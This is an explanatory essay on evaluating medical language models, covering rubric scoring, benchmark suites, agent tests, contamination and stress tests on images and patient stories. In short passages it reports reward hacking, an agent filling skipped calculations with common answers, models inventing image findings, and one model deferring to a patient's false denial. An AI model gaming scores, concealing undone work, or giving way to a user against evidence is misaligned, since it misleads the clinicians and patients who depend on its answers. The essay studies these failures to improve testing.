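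A high examination score is also weak evidence of skill in practice. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 39 benchmarks from 2017 to 2025, found scores of 84 to 90 percent on tests of knowledge, 45 to 69 percent on tests of clinical practice, and 40 to 50 percent on safety assessments. The review reports a gap of 39 to 45 points between knowledge and practice, but this compares the examination scores with the bottom of the practice range. Measured from the top of that range, the gap is 15 to 21 points. The two groups of tests also use different scoring rules, and earning 60 percent of the points on a marking scheme is not equivalent to answering 60 percent of questions correctly. The review gives good reason to test practice separately, but its figures are a poor measure of how much worse the models perform in practice.

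### Points from a rubric

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries to test how models reply in realistic health conversations, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a freely available version of the test. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric listing things that a good reply should contain or that a bad one might. Each item carries points, which are negative for wrong or harmful content. A second language model decides which items the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those items divided by the total positive points available. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists the qualities that the rubrics assess, including accuracy, completeness, communication and whether the reply sends people to a doctor when it should.

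Suppose a user writes that her father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes and asks whether an antacid would help. An invented rubric for this conversation might look like this.

| Item | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about breathlessness or sweating | +3 | 0 | 3 |
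| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Score | out of 20 | 17 (85%) | 12 (60%) |

Reply B contradicts itself, and a daughter who followed the wrong half could miss the period when treatment works best. It still scores 60 percent because its good content offsets the bad. The benchmark then averages scores over all conversations, so a model that always gives fair replies can have the same average as one that is usually excellent and occasionally dangerous.

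OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September and corrected on 22 September, gives these results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The Hard version keeps the more difficult conversations, and the Consensus version keeps rubric items that at least two physicians validated. All scores include a length adjustment because longer replies have more chances to meet positive items. On HealthBench, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains as much for every 500 below. The adjustment is large compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6 before the adjustment, but Terra's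 replies were about 520 characters longer on average, and both models scored 57.0 after it.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistencies in rubrics and grading obscure any real difference between models, so a benchmark can evidently saturate at 58 out of 100. Results that OpenAI published in August 2025 also suggest a ceiling. GPT-4o scored 32.0 and the later o3 scored 59.8, with no length adjustment indicated. Astra's unadjusted score in September 2026 was 56.9, lower than o3's a year earlier. Shorter replies or a change in grading could explain the lower score more easily than worse medical advice could.

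OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026 to test models on tasks clinicians use them for: consultations, documentation and medical research. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses in models, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. This helps to tell good models apart, but it makes the mix of conversations in the test differ from that in real use. If hard conversations made up 10 percent of real use and 35 percent of the test, a model that scored 80 on ordinary conversations and 40 on hard ones would score 66 on the test and 76 in real use.

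Comparisons between companies need more caution. *GPT-6 Astra*, published by OpenAI at the model's launch, listed HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Fable 5.1 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI had built the test, run the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. The correction on 22 September raised Astra's score by 1.3 points because of a misconfigured test run, a change larger than the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When Fable 5.1 refused a prompt, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers had a similar problem with Fable 5, which refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Scores obtained this way measure two models together, though a doctor using the product may get the same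 mixture.

### Suites of many tasks

A single test covers little of what hospitals want from a language model. MedHELM, by Bedi and colleagues, extends Stanford's general test suite HELM to medicine, with tasks from many parts of clinical work, such as writing notes, replying to patients and handling administration. It uses several language models as judges when a task has no single right answer. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, object that most of MedHELM's datasets are restricted, so other groups cannot repeat the evaluation.

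Medmarks is an open collection of medical benchmarks for language models. When it appeared in May 2026, it had 30 benchmarks and results for 61 models, some in several configurations. One part has answers that a program can check, including examination questions and medical calculations, and the other has open-ended tasks that language models grade. The benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. The models tested averaged 0.83 on questions about public health and 0.78 on MedQA, but 0.44 on calculations done without a calculator and 0.24 on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

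Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate, a weighted measure of how often each model does better than the others. The score depends on which models are compared and is not the share of questions a model gets right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the checkable part with 0.66. On the open-ended part, GPT-5.2 led with 0.64 and Gemini came eighth with 0.47. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difference between the rankings matters when choosing a model, because a hospital that wanted help with writing would have picked the wrong one from the checkable ranking.

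### Agents in simulated record systems

An agent is a language model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal, for example by searching a patient's record, calculating a dose and placing an order. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) describes how tests of such work developed. EHRSQL tested whether models could turn clinicians' questions into database queries, and included some questions that the database could not answer. MedAgentBench placed physician-written cases in a virtual record system, and later benchmarks added repeated admissions and long sequences of work.

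*PhysicianBench* (2026) is one of the most demanding benchmarks of medical language models. Its tasks come from 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls each. Scripts check 670 intermediate results across the benchmark, such as whether the agent ordered the right drug. In May 2026, the best of 12 agents completed 46 percent of tasks, and the best open-source agent completed 19 percent. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that got each of 27 steps right 97 percent of the time would finish only about 44 percent of tasks (0.97²⁷) if a single mistake spoiled the task.

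Microsoft Research released HealthAgentBench in June 2026. According to Sina's Chinese-language article *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026), the best of ten systems, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex software, solved about 42 percent of that version's 54 tasks. The same model solved 35 percent through Copilot CLI, so the software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the choice of model.

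*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that had 75 tasks in nine categories by October. The agent receives patient data, a short instruction and a computer terminal, and must work out how to do the task. In one category, it gets a patient's series of chest X-rays and a report to which the testers have added errors, and must write a corrected version. In another, it searches eight tables with more than 800,000 rows for planted mistakes, such as impossible blood pressures. Scoring is all or nothing, so a CT task counts as solved only if the agent classifies every abnormality on the scan correctly.

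Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 of the 75 tasks, or 57.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 each, and Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, solved 24. The improvement on the June figure of 42 percent cannot be interpreted exactly because Microsoft changed both the tasks and the models. Each agent had only one attempt per task. With so few tasks, the 95 percent interval around Opus 5.5's result runs from about 46 to 68 percent, so its five-task lead over Astra is modest evidence that it is better.

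The category scores are more informative than the total. Opus 5.5 marked tumour areas correctly on nine of ten pathology slides, yet no agent solved more than three of ten CT tasks or two of ten MRI tasks. The reason for the low CT and MRI scores is uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that some agents examined the relevant slices and still disagreed with the reference labels, but the way the software presented the images may also have contributed. The CT score also understates the agents' accuracy on single findings, because a task counts as solved only if every finding is correct. An agent that judged each of ten findings correctly 90 percent of the time would get all ten right on about 35 percent of scans.

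Opus 5 answered 48 of 51 questions about hospital records correctly when it received them in five batches, but only 27 when it received them all at once. When it received them all at once, it left 24 calculations undone and filled in those answers with the most common responses from the example data, which a score based only on the answers would not have revealed. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways.

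### Contamination and grading errors

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close copies, during training. If it has memorised a share m of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is

m + (1 − m)a.

A model could score 90 percent by memorising a fifth of the questions and answering 87.5 percent of the rest correctly, or by memorising half and answering 80 percent of the rest correctly. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, since companies do not publish their full training data. Questions that have been on the internet for years, like those of MedQA, are the most likely to have been memorised.

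Benchmark designers can partly prevent models from looking up or memorising answers. HealthAgentBench keeps the answers in a separate program, gives patient files neutral names and blocks web searches. However, some of its tasks come from older datasets that models may have been trained on. MedHELM's restricted data offer better protection but limit the replication that Warner and colleagues want. A blind test set, which a proposed framework for reactor models also uses, goes further by withholding the answers from developers altogether. Changing the questions can reveal some memorisation, and some models score lower even when only the order of the answer options changes.

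Training for a benchmark can also be legitimate. Eight of the Medmarks benchmarks have separate training questions, and Warner and colleagues offer a trainable subset for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for right answers. A model trained on this subset has not seen the test questions, but they come from the same distribution as its training questions, so its score is a weaker guide to its performance on other tasks. Warner and colleagues found that medically trained models outperformed their general counterparts. Some of that advantage may come from practice with the same kinds of question.

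Grading introduces errors, even on multiple-choice questions. Warner and colleagues found that models lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format, so they wrote a marking program that was more tolerant of formatting. For open-ended tasks, they usually averaged the scores of two judge models to reduce the effect of either model's bias. Their human graders preferred different judge models for different benchmarks. Some newer judge models could use their medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers, but this adds errors when the judge is wrong.

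The usual check is to compare a model's grades with a physician's, but simple agreement flatters both. Suppose each marks 80 percent of rubric items as met. Even if they marked at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model judge and a physician agree on 84 percent of items and would agree on 68 percent by chance, κ (kappa) is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Physicians also disagree with one another, so a low kappa may reflect a vague rubric as much as a bad judge. The choice of judge also affects scores. Medmarks runs HealthBench with GPT-5 mini instead of the slower and more expensive GPT-4.1, so its HealthBench scores are not interchangeable with those from the original grader.

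### Tests that share a name for a skill

Several benchmarks are meant to measure how well an agent works with patient records, but their results differ widely. *MedUIGym* (November 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra on a subset of the tasks from two of them. The model solved 100 percent of the MedAgentBench tasks and 10 percent of the PhysicianBench tasks. MedAgentBench includes tasks such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level, while PhysicianBench requires every part of a workflow to succeed. A supplier could honestly advertise either figure as a measure of skill with health records.

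The same benchmark can yield different results in different settings. The best agent in *MedUIGym* solved 3.0 percent of the full set of PhysicianBench tasks, against the 46 percent reported in May. Its agents had to use a graphical interface, clicking and typing as staff would, which probably accounts for much of the drop. Rankings can also depend on a single task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54.4 to Kimi K3's 53.5 on tasks from the training distribution, but 41.4 to Kimi's 47.8 on tasks from outside it. Nearly two thirds of the gap on the outside tasks came from predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, where DeepSeek was right 31.1 percent of the time and Kimi 68.3 percent.

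Combined scores make weak results on individual tests harder to see. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, with a score of 65, after its release in November 2026. Half of the index comes from tests of general office work, tool use and reasoning. The rest covers health knowledge, avoiding made-up answers, and long medical records of the kind that insurance staff review. On Artificial Analysis' test of long records, *MLCR-AA*, Fable 5.2 passed only 43.9 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41.7 percent. Those figures would be more useful than the overall score to a hospital that wanted a model to summarise long records.

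*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes reporting the model's competence alongside the agent's execution of tasks and its performance in a simulated workflow. The simulation would test, for example, whether the agent recovers from an interruption or hands over a case with nothing missing. Success would support claims only about the simulated episodes. Showing that the agent saves time or keeps patients safe would require a study with real staff, and members of the public have done markedly worse with language models than the models did alone.

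Another approach lets users choose the questions. In Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, clinicians type in their own queries, compare replies from two randomly chosen models and vote for one. These questions are closer to what clinicians ask in practice than a fixed set is, at least for clinicians who volunteer. But clinicians vote for the reply they prefer, and they can prefer a wrong one because it is fluent.

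### Why benchmarks remain useful

Benchmarks are cheap to run. One run of all 75 HealthAgentBench tasks cost between about $120 and $354 for the three agents with the best balance of cost and success, whereas the statistical tests of motor relays at EDF cost at least £50,000 and took two years. Developers release new models every few months, which is too often to run a clinical trial on each one, but a hospital can rerun a benchmark on each version before it accepts an update.

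Benchmarks are also good for comparing models, because an unusually easy or hard selection of cases affects all the models alike. There is some evidence that improvement on one benchmark carries over to other tests. OpenAI found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other held-out evaluations much better than gains on the older HealthBench versions did, although these held-out evaluations are internal to OpenAI.

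Low scores are often more useful than high ones. An agent that cannot find a magnesium level in a simulated record is unlikely to find one in a busier real record, and the hospital can reject the agent before it is used on any patient. A perfect score on the same task only justifies giving the agent harder tests.

### Grading the route to an answer

Most of these benchmarks score the result of a task and give little weight to how the agent reached it. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, July 2026) argues that this is inadequate for medicine, where a correct diagnosis after excessive or badly ordered tests is not equivalent to one reached efficiently. It proposes grading the whole sequence of decisions on three further qualities.

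In one example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain. Action appropriateness measures whether each step is sensible at that point, such as taking a history before choosing blood tests. Process safety covers dangerous steps and omissions, including performing an invasive procedure without good reason or recommending a drug before checking for contraindications. Resource stewardship covers unnecessary tests, referrals and costs. Two agents could both diagnose appendicitis and get full marks on a final-answer benchmark, even if one had ordered every available scan and never asked about allergies.

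Good doctors may manage the same patient in different ways, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to define a range of acceptable practice. Panels of clinicians would set this range using guidelines, simulated encounters and records of actual care, and revise it as practice changes. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A panel might also penalize an unusual approach that is better than current practice, or accept a common one that is wasteful.

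The new measures could also lead to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without becoming more useful. If a benchmark deducted points for every test ordered, an agent could score well on stewardship by ordering too few tests, and so miss the occasional serious illness. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would match the strictness of the evaluation to the agent's role. An agent that suggests clinical trials to a panel of cancer specialists can be allowed some irrelevant suggestions, because the specialists will discard them, but one that carries out clinical work on its own would have to meet a stricter standard.

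## Stress tests that alter the input on purpose

A model that reads a chest X-ray and a model that guesses from the wording of the question can get the same benchmark score, so the score does not show why a model's answers were right. A stress test can distinguish the two models if the tester decides beforehand how each change to the input should affect the answer.

Some changes to a test input, such as shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, should not affect the model's answer, while others should. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) pairs each medical image with two captions, one correct and one with a single medical term swapped for a random substitute. A model that understands the image should accept the first caption and reject the second. Testers need both kinds of change because a program that always answered "yes" would pass every test where the answer should stay the same.

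A common measure is the flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that change:

flip rate = correct answers that change / answers correct before the change.

If a model reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly and changes 8 of those 80 answers when the tester darkens the films, its flip rate is 10 percent. Ideally, the flip rate is zero when the alteration leaves the right answer the same and 100 percent when it reverses the right answer.

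### Equal scores, different failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) was an early demonstration that models can do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many such models. Arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developer gets.

The paper's simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the first weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection. Early data determine this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with infections of 5 days and β = 0.15 with infections of 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day. In the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected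 at once peaks at about 6 percent with the first pair and about 30 percent with the second. The pair that training produces depends on the starting value for D.

Neural networks have far more parameters that training can leave undetermined. The Google team trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. After confirming that the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data, the team stress-tested them all. Fifty copies of an ordinary image classifier averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the standard test, with a spread of only 0.11 points. On pixelated or otherwise degraded versions of the same pictures, the spread was sometimes orders of magnitude wider.

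*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes two medical versions of the experiment. The first tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The second tested models that recognise skin conditions, scoring them separately on patients with different skin types. In both cases, the choice of seed affected performance more in the stress test than in ordinary testing. The skin-type result is less certain because laypeople estimated the types from photographs and may have mislabelled some.

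The team tested whether the copies with the best held-out scores also did best under stress. If they did, the wide spread would matter less, because a developer could pick the top scorer. It built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, using data from mostly British volunteers. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on other British volunteers and on non-British volunteers was only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement, so choosing the best model on British data would hardly have improved predictions for the non-British group.

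For a hospital, this means that a stress-test result applies only to the trained copy of the model that was tested. If a supplier retrains the model, even with the same code and data, the new copy needs its own test.

### Taking away the image

Language models that accept images can take an extra shortcut, because the text of the question may give away the answer. In 2025, researchers ran a series of stress tests on six of these models, using medical questions with images. They first deleted the image. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,141 questions from the journal JAMA and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

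| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 |

DeepSeek-VL2's NEJM score with images comes from a larger set of 947 questions. Many JAMA questions describe the patient so fully that a doctor could also answer without the picture, so the small losses on JAMA do not prove cheating. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks agreed, judging the JAMA questions demanding but mostly solvable from the text, and the NEJM questions demanding in both reasoning and image interpretation.

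The second test used only NEJM questions that require the image, with five options each, so a model without the image should score about 20 percent by guessing. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7 percent, Gemini 37.1 and o4-mini 33.7. With it, these four scored between 59 and 67 percent. GPT-4o had the lowest score without the image, 3.4 percent, because it usually declined to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

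In the third test, the researchers shuffled the answer options of these questions. Without the image, accuracy fell from 37.7 to 32.0 percent for GPT-5, from 37.7 to 31.4 for o3 and from 37.1 to 33.1 for Gemini, while o4-mini stayed at 33.7. With the image, GPT-5, Gemini and o3 gained two to five points and o4-mini lost three. The percentages fit a set of 175 questions, so GPT-5's fall without the image would be ten answers. That is only modest evidence that it relied on the position of the options.

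Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. As one, two, three and then all four were replaced with other plausible ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7 percent to 33.1, 29.2, 24.3 and 20.0 percent, which is chance level. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini also ended at or just below chance. Much of the models' earlier success without the image therefore came from the particular wrong options in the original questions, which they may have memorised or found easy to eliminate. With the image, replacing the options instead raised scores to between 84 and 93 percent for all five models tested. The researchers took this to mean that the models relied more on the image once the textual clues were gone, but the new wrong options may also have been easier to rule out from the image.

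In the fifth test, the researchers swapped the image for one that supported a different option and left the text alone, so the right answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, Gemini's from 80.8 to 47.5, o3's from 76.7 to 52.5 and o4-mini's from 71.7 to 37.5. Only GPT-4o improved, from 36.7 to 41.7. The equivalent error in a hospital would be to give the diagnosis that typically fits the patient's story when the scan shows something else.

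A manual check of the models' written reasoning showed that they justified some correct answers with features that were not in the image. When a model misread the image at the start, its later steps often reinforced the error. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, for every model except o4-mini. A doctor therefore cannot treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the model used the scan.

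### Newer models

All six models are now out of date. In a June 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, against 69 for the best earlier model, so newer models do better but still fall well short of 100. A single total is also hard to interpret. The original experiments averaged five tests into a robustness score, but the first test penalised a model for losing accuracy without the image and the second penalised it for keeping too much. A model that learned to rely more on images could therefore do worse on the first test and better on the second.

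*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) ran a similar removal test on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models, using three medical and three general benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it does not subtract lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70 percent with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71 percent of its accuracy.

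A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-reading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. The questions must therefore contain patterns that reveal the answers, so a high score on this benchmark does not show that a model can read an X-ray.

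Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse under this instruction than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. Questions that pass the designers' filter may therefore still be answerable without the image. Human reviewers may miss them too. The clinicians in the 2025 experiments rated VQA-RAD as dependent on its images, yet models also did well on it without them.

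When asked about missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average, and most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time under instructions common in benchmark testing. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. It reported disease more often than a normal result or no diagnosis. Its frequent findings included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, so a failed upload could produce an urgent false diagnosis.

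Results for a more recent model, Claude Opus 5, show why flip rates need to be read together with accuracy. The PSF-Med Leaderboard compares a model's answers to pairs of chest X-ray questions that apparently differ only in wording. Opus 5 changed its answer in 137 of 2,368 pairs (5.8 percent) from one image collection and in 205 of 1,934 (10.6 percent) from another. The right answer to every question from the second collection was "yes", but Opus 5 said "yes" only 15 percent of the time. Most of its answers to those questions were therefore wrong, even though they usually stayed the same when the wording changed.

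### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing the image is a flawed test because the result depends on how the model responds to a missing image. One model refuses to answer and another always says "no", but neither response shows how the model uses an ordinary X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) instead kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. The answer should have stayed the same when the new X-ray had the same label for the finding in question, and changed when it had the opposite label.

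The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that changed. A perfect model would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. All the systems are open-weight, so anyone can download them. RAD-DINO, which receives the image but no text, serves as a reference.

| System | New X-ray, same label | New X-ray, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
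| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Mistral changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so its answers did not follow the finding. A tester who ran only the opposite-label swap might have concluded that Mistral made some use of the X-ray.

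The first four systems clearly used the image, yet they repeated roughly half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray showed the opposite. Some of this may be due to misreading the X-rays rather than ignoring them. The difference between the two columns equals the system's sensitivity plus its specificity on the new X-rays, minus 100 points. Gemma's difference of about 31 points could, for example, reflect a sensitivity and specificity of about 65 percent each, which a system that uses the image but reads X-rays poorly might achieve.

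Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal all this. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, answered 55.3 percent of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions correctly, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. On the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 percent, higher than Gemma, because it nearly always answered "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored 50 to 73 percent. Lotfinia and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, so these scores do not show how far AI in general lags behind radiologists. The swap itself can be applied to any model that answers questions about images.

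When the models received a photograph of a cat in place of every X-ray, only Gemma responded sensibly. It usually declined to answer, replying "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen and MedGemma reported that the finding was absent.

### Imitating another scanner

A common way to stress-test an image classifier is to blur, brighten or sharpen its test images. These changes are easy to make, but a hospital's X-rays are less likely to become blurred than to come from a different scanner. Developers also often train models on slightly altered images to make them robust, so the test may use the same kinds of alteration as the training. Real images from the new scanner would make a better test, but the developer may not have enough of them with confirmed diagnoses.

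*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a patient's X-ray to look as if another make of scanner had recorded it, or as if the patient were of the other sex. A network compresses each image into a set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. During training, the network also receives the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex, so it can learn which image features go with each. To create a counterfactual, the tester compresses an image, changes the scanner label and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. Ideally, only the features linked to the scanner change and the patient's anatomy stays the same.

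To check whether counterfactual images predict how a classifier will perform on real ones, Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner. They recorded how each classifier's performance changed on counterfactual images and on real images from the other make. They repeated this for a shift in patients' sex, for both shifts at once, and for classifiers of breast density in mammograms from four scanners. For comparison, they tested five standard image changes: gamma (which alters mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

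The table gives two measures of how well each test predicted the real results. Pearson's r measures how closely predicted and real changes follow a straight line. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of results ranked in the correct order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

| Shift | r, counterfactual | r, best standard change | τ, counterfactual | τ, best standard change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
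| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

Counterfactual images also predicted well whether a classifier's performance would rise or fall. Classifiers trained on Philips X-rays did better on images from the other make, IDC, while those trained on IDC X-rays did worse on Philips images. The counterfactuals reproduced both effects for every model. They predicted the direction of change correctly in 96 percent of the mammogram comparisons and 83 percent of the comparisons by sex.

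The high correlation for scanners overstates how well the method can choose between models. The 18 results come from nine classifiers, each tested in both directions of the scanner change. A method that correctly predicted which direction was harmful, but ranked the classifiers within each direction at random, would still get all 81 comparisons between the two groups right, out of 153 comparisons overall. Its τ would average about 0.53, slightly more than the counterfactuals' 0.49. The scanner results therefore support using the method to predict whether a new machine will cause trouble, but give little support for using it to pick the classifier that will handle the change best. The combined shift gives better evidence of ranking ability.

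The size of the predicted change was less reliable. For the move to Philips scanners, the counterfactuals had an average error of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.041 for the standard changes. For the move to IDC, blur did as well as the counterfactuals, and for one mammography scanner all five standard changes were more accurate. Stammel and colleagues applied each standard change at only one strength, so blur at a better-chosen strength might have predicted better.

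The generator must also be trained on images from the new scanner, although these don't need diagnoses. A hospital with a few thousand unlabelled X-rays from a new machine might use the method, but a developer cannot use it for a machine that has not yet produced any images. The results for recorded sex also need careful interpretation, because the generated images may include other differences between the men and women in the data, such as how staff positioned them.

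### Patients who ramble and contradict themselves

Examination questions present symptoms in order and in medical language, while real patients wander off the subject, get frightened, and sometimes deny things that their blood tests show. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, measured how such behaviour affects the performance of seven language models. Clinicians wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six types of alteration, and each model received every case in both an unaltered and an altered version.

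One change added 30 to 50 percent irrelevant detail. Others replaced medical terms with the patient's own words, introduced a conflict between the patient's story and the test results, added emotional language, or told events out of order. The last changed the patient's sex, age or place of residence in ways that should not affect the judgement. The models scored similarly on the unaltered versions, and five of the seven answered 39 of 40 questions about urgency correctly.

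The models differed in how they handled contradictions. In one case, a patient insists that he does not drink, while his liver tests point strongly to alcohol. GPT-5 recognised the disease in the clean version but dropped the diagnosis after the denial. In all, it reversed 9 of the 33 answers it had originally got right, a flip rate of 27 percent, compared with 6 percent for DeepSeek, 10 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 15 percent for Qwen3-Max. In five of the nine cases, the other three models all kept the right answer. Shen and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable makes them defer to the patient. This fits the pattern, but they did not test it by comparing versions of GPT-5 with and without that training.

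Everyday language did little harm to the four large models, each of which changed 2 of 39 correct judgements of urgency. Emotional language had opposite effects on different models. To measure it, Shen and colleagues scored how efficiently a model extracted the clinical facts:

index = recall × purity / log₁₀(number of tokens + 1).

Recall is the share of relevant facts that the model found, purity is the share of its extracted facts that were correct, and tokens are the word fragments in its reply. The formula would give a 99-token reply a score of at most 0.5, but the published scores go above 6, so they must include a scaling factor. A constant factor would not affect comparisons between models. GPT-5's score fell by 39 percent when the patient was distressed, while DeepSeek's rose by 25 percent and Gemini's by 40 percent. Differences in reply length may explain some of these changes,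 because doubling a reply from 200 to 400 tokens lowers the score by about 12 percent even if the content is equally good.

One of the lowest flip rates came from a weak model, Qwen-Int4, a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to run on cheaper hardware. It reversed only about 5 percent of its answers when patients contradicted their test results, slightly fewer than DeepSeek. But it extracted few of the relevant facts from noisy stories, and it may have kept its answers because it failed to detect the contradiction. Shen and colleagues attribute much of its weakness to compression, but they compared it with the larger Qwen3-Max, so the difference in size could also explain that weakness.

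Medical training made another model less stable. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed 27 percent of its correct answers when contradicted, while a copy with additional medical training reversed half of its own (14 of 28). The copy also gave different judgements for 13 of 40 pairs of patients who differed only in their personal details, compared with 6 for the original. Warner and colleagues had found that medically trained models did better than general ones on the Medmarks benchmarks. Both findings can hold, because extra training can improve answers to unaltered questions and still make a model easier to mislead. One small model is too little evidence to conclude that medical training usually has this second effect.

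With only 40 cases for each change, differences of a few answers mean little. Clinicians from one institution wrote all the cases, and a language model graded the replies, though its grades closely matched those of clinicians on a subset. The model rankings will also soon be out of date. The useful finding is that models with nearly identical scores on clean cases can differ fourfold in how often they give in to a mistaken patient.

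### The same model on different machines

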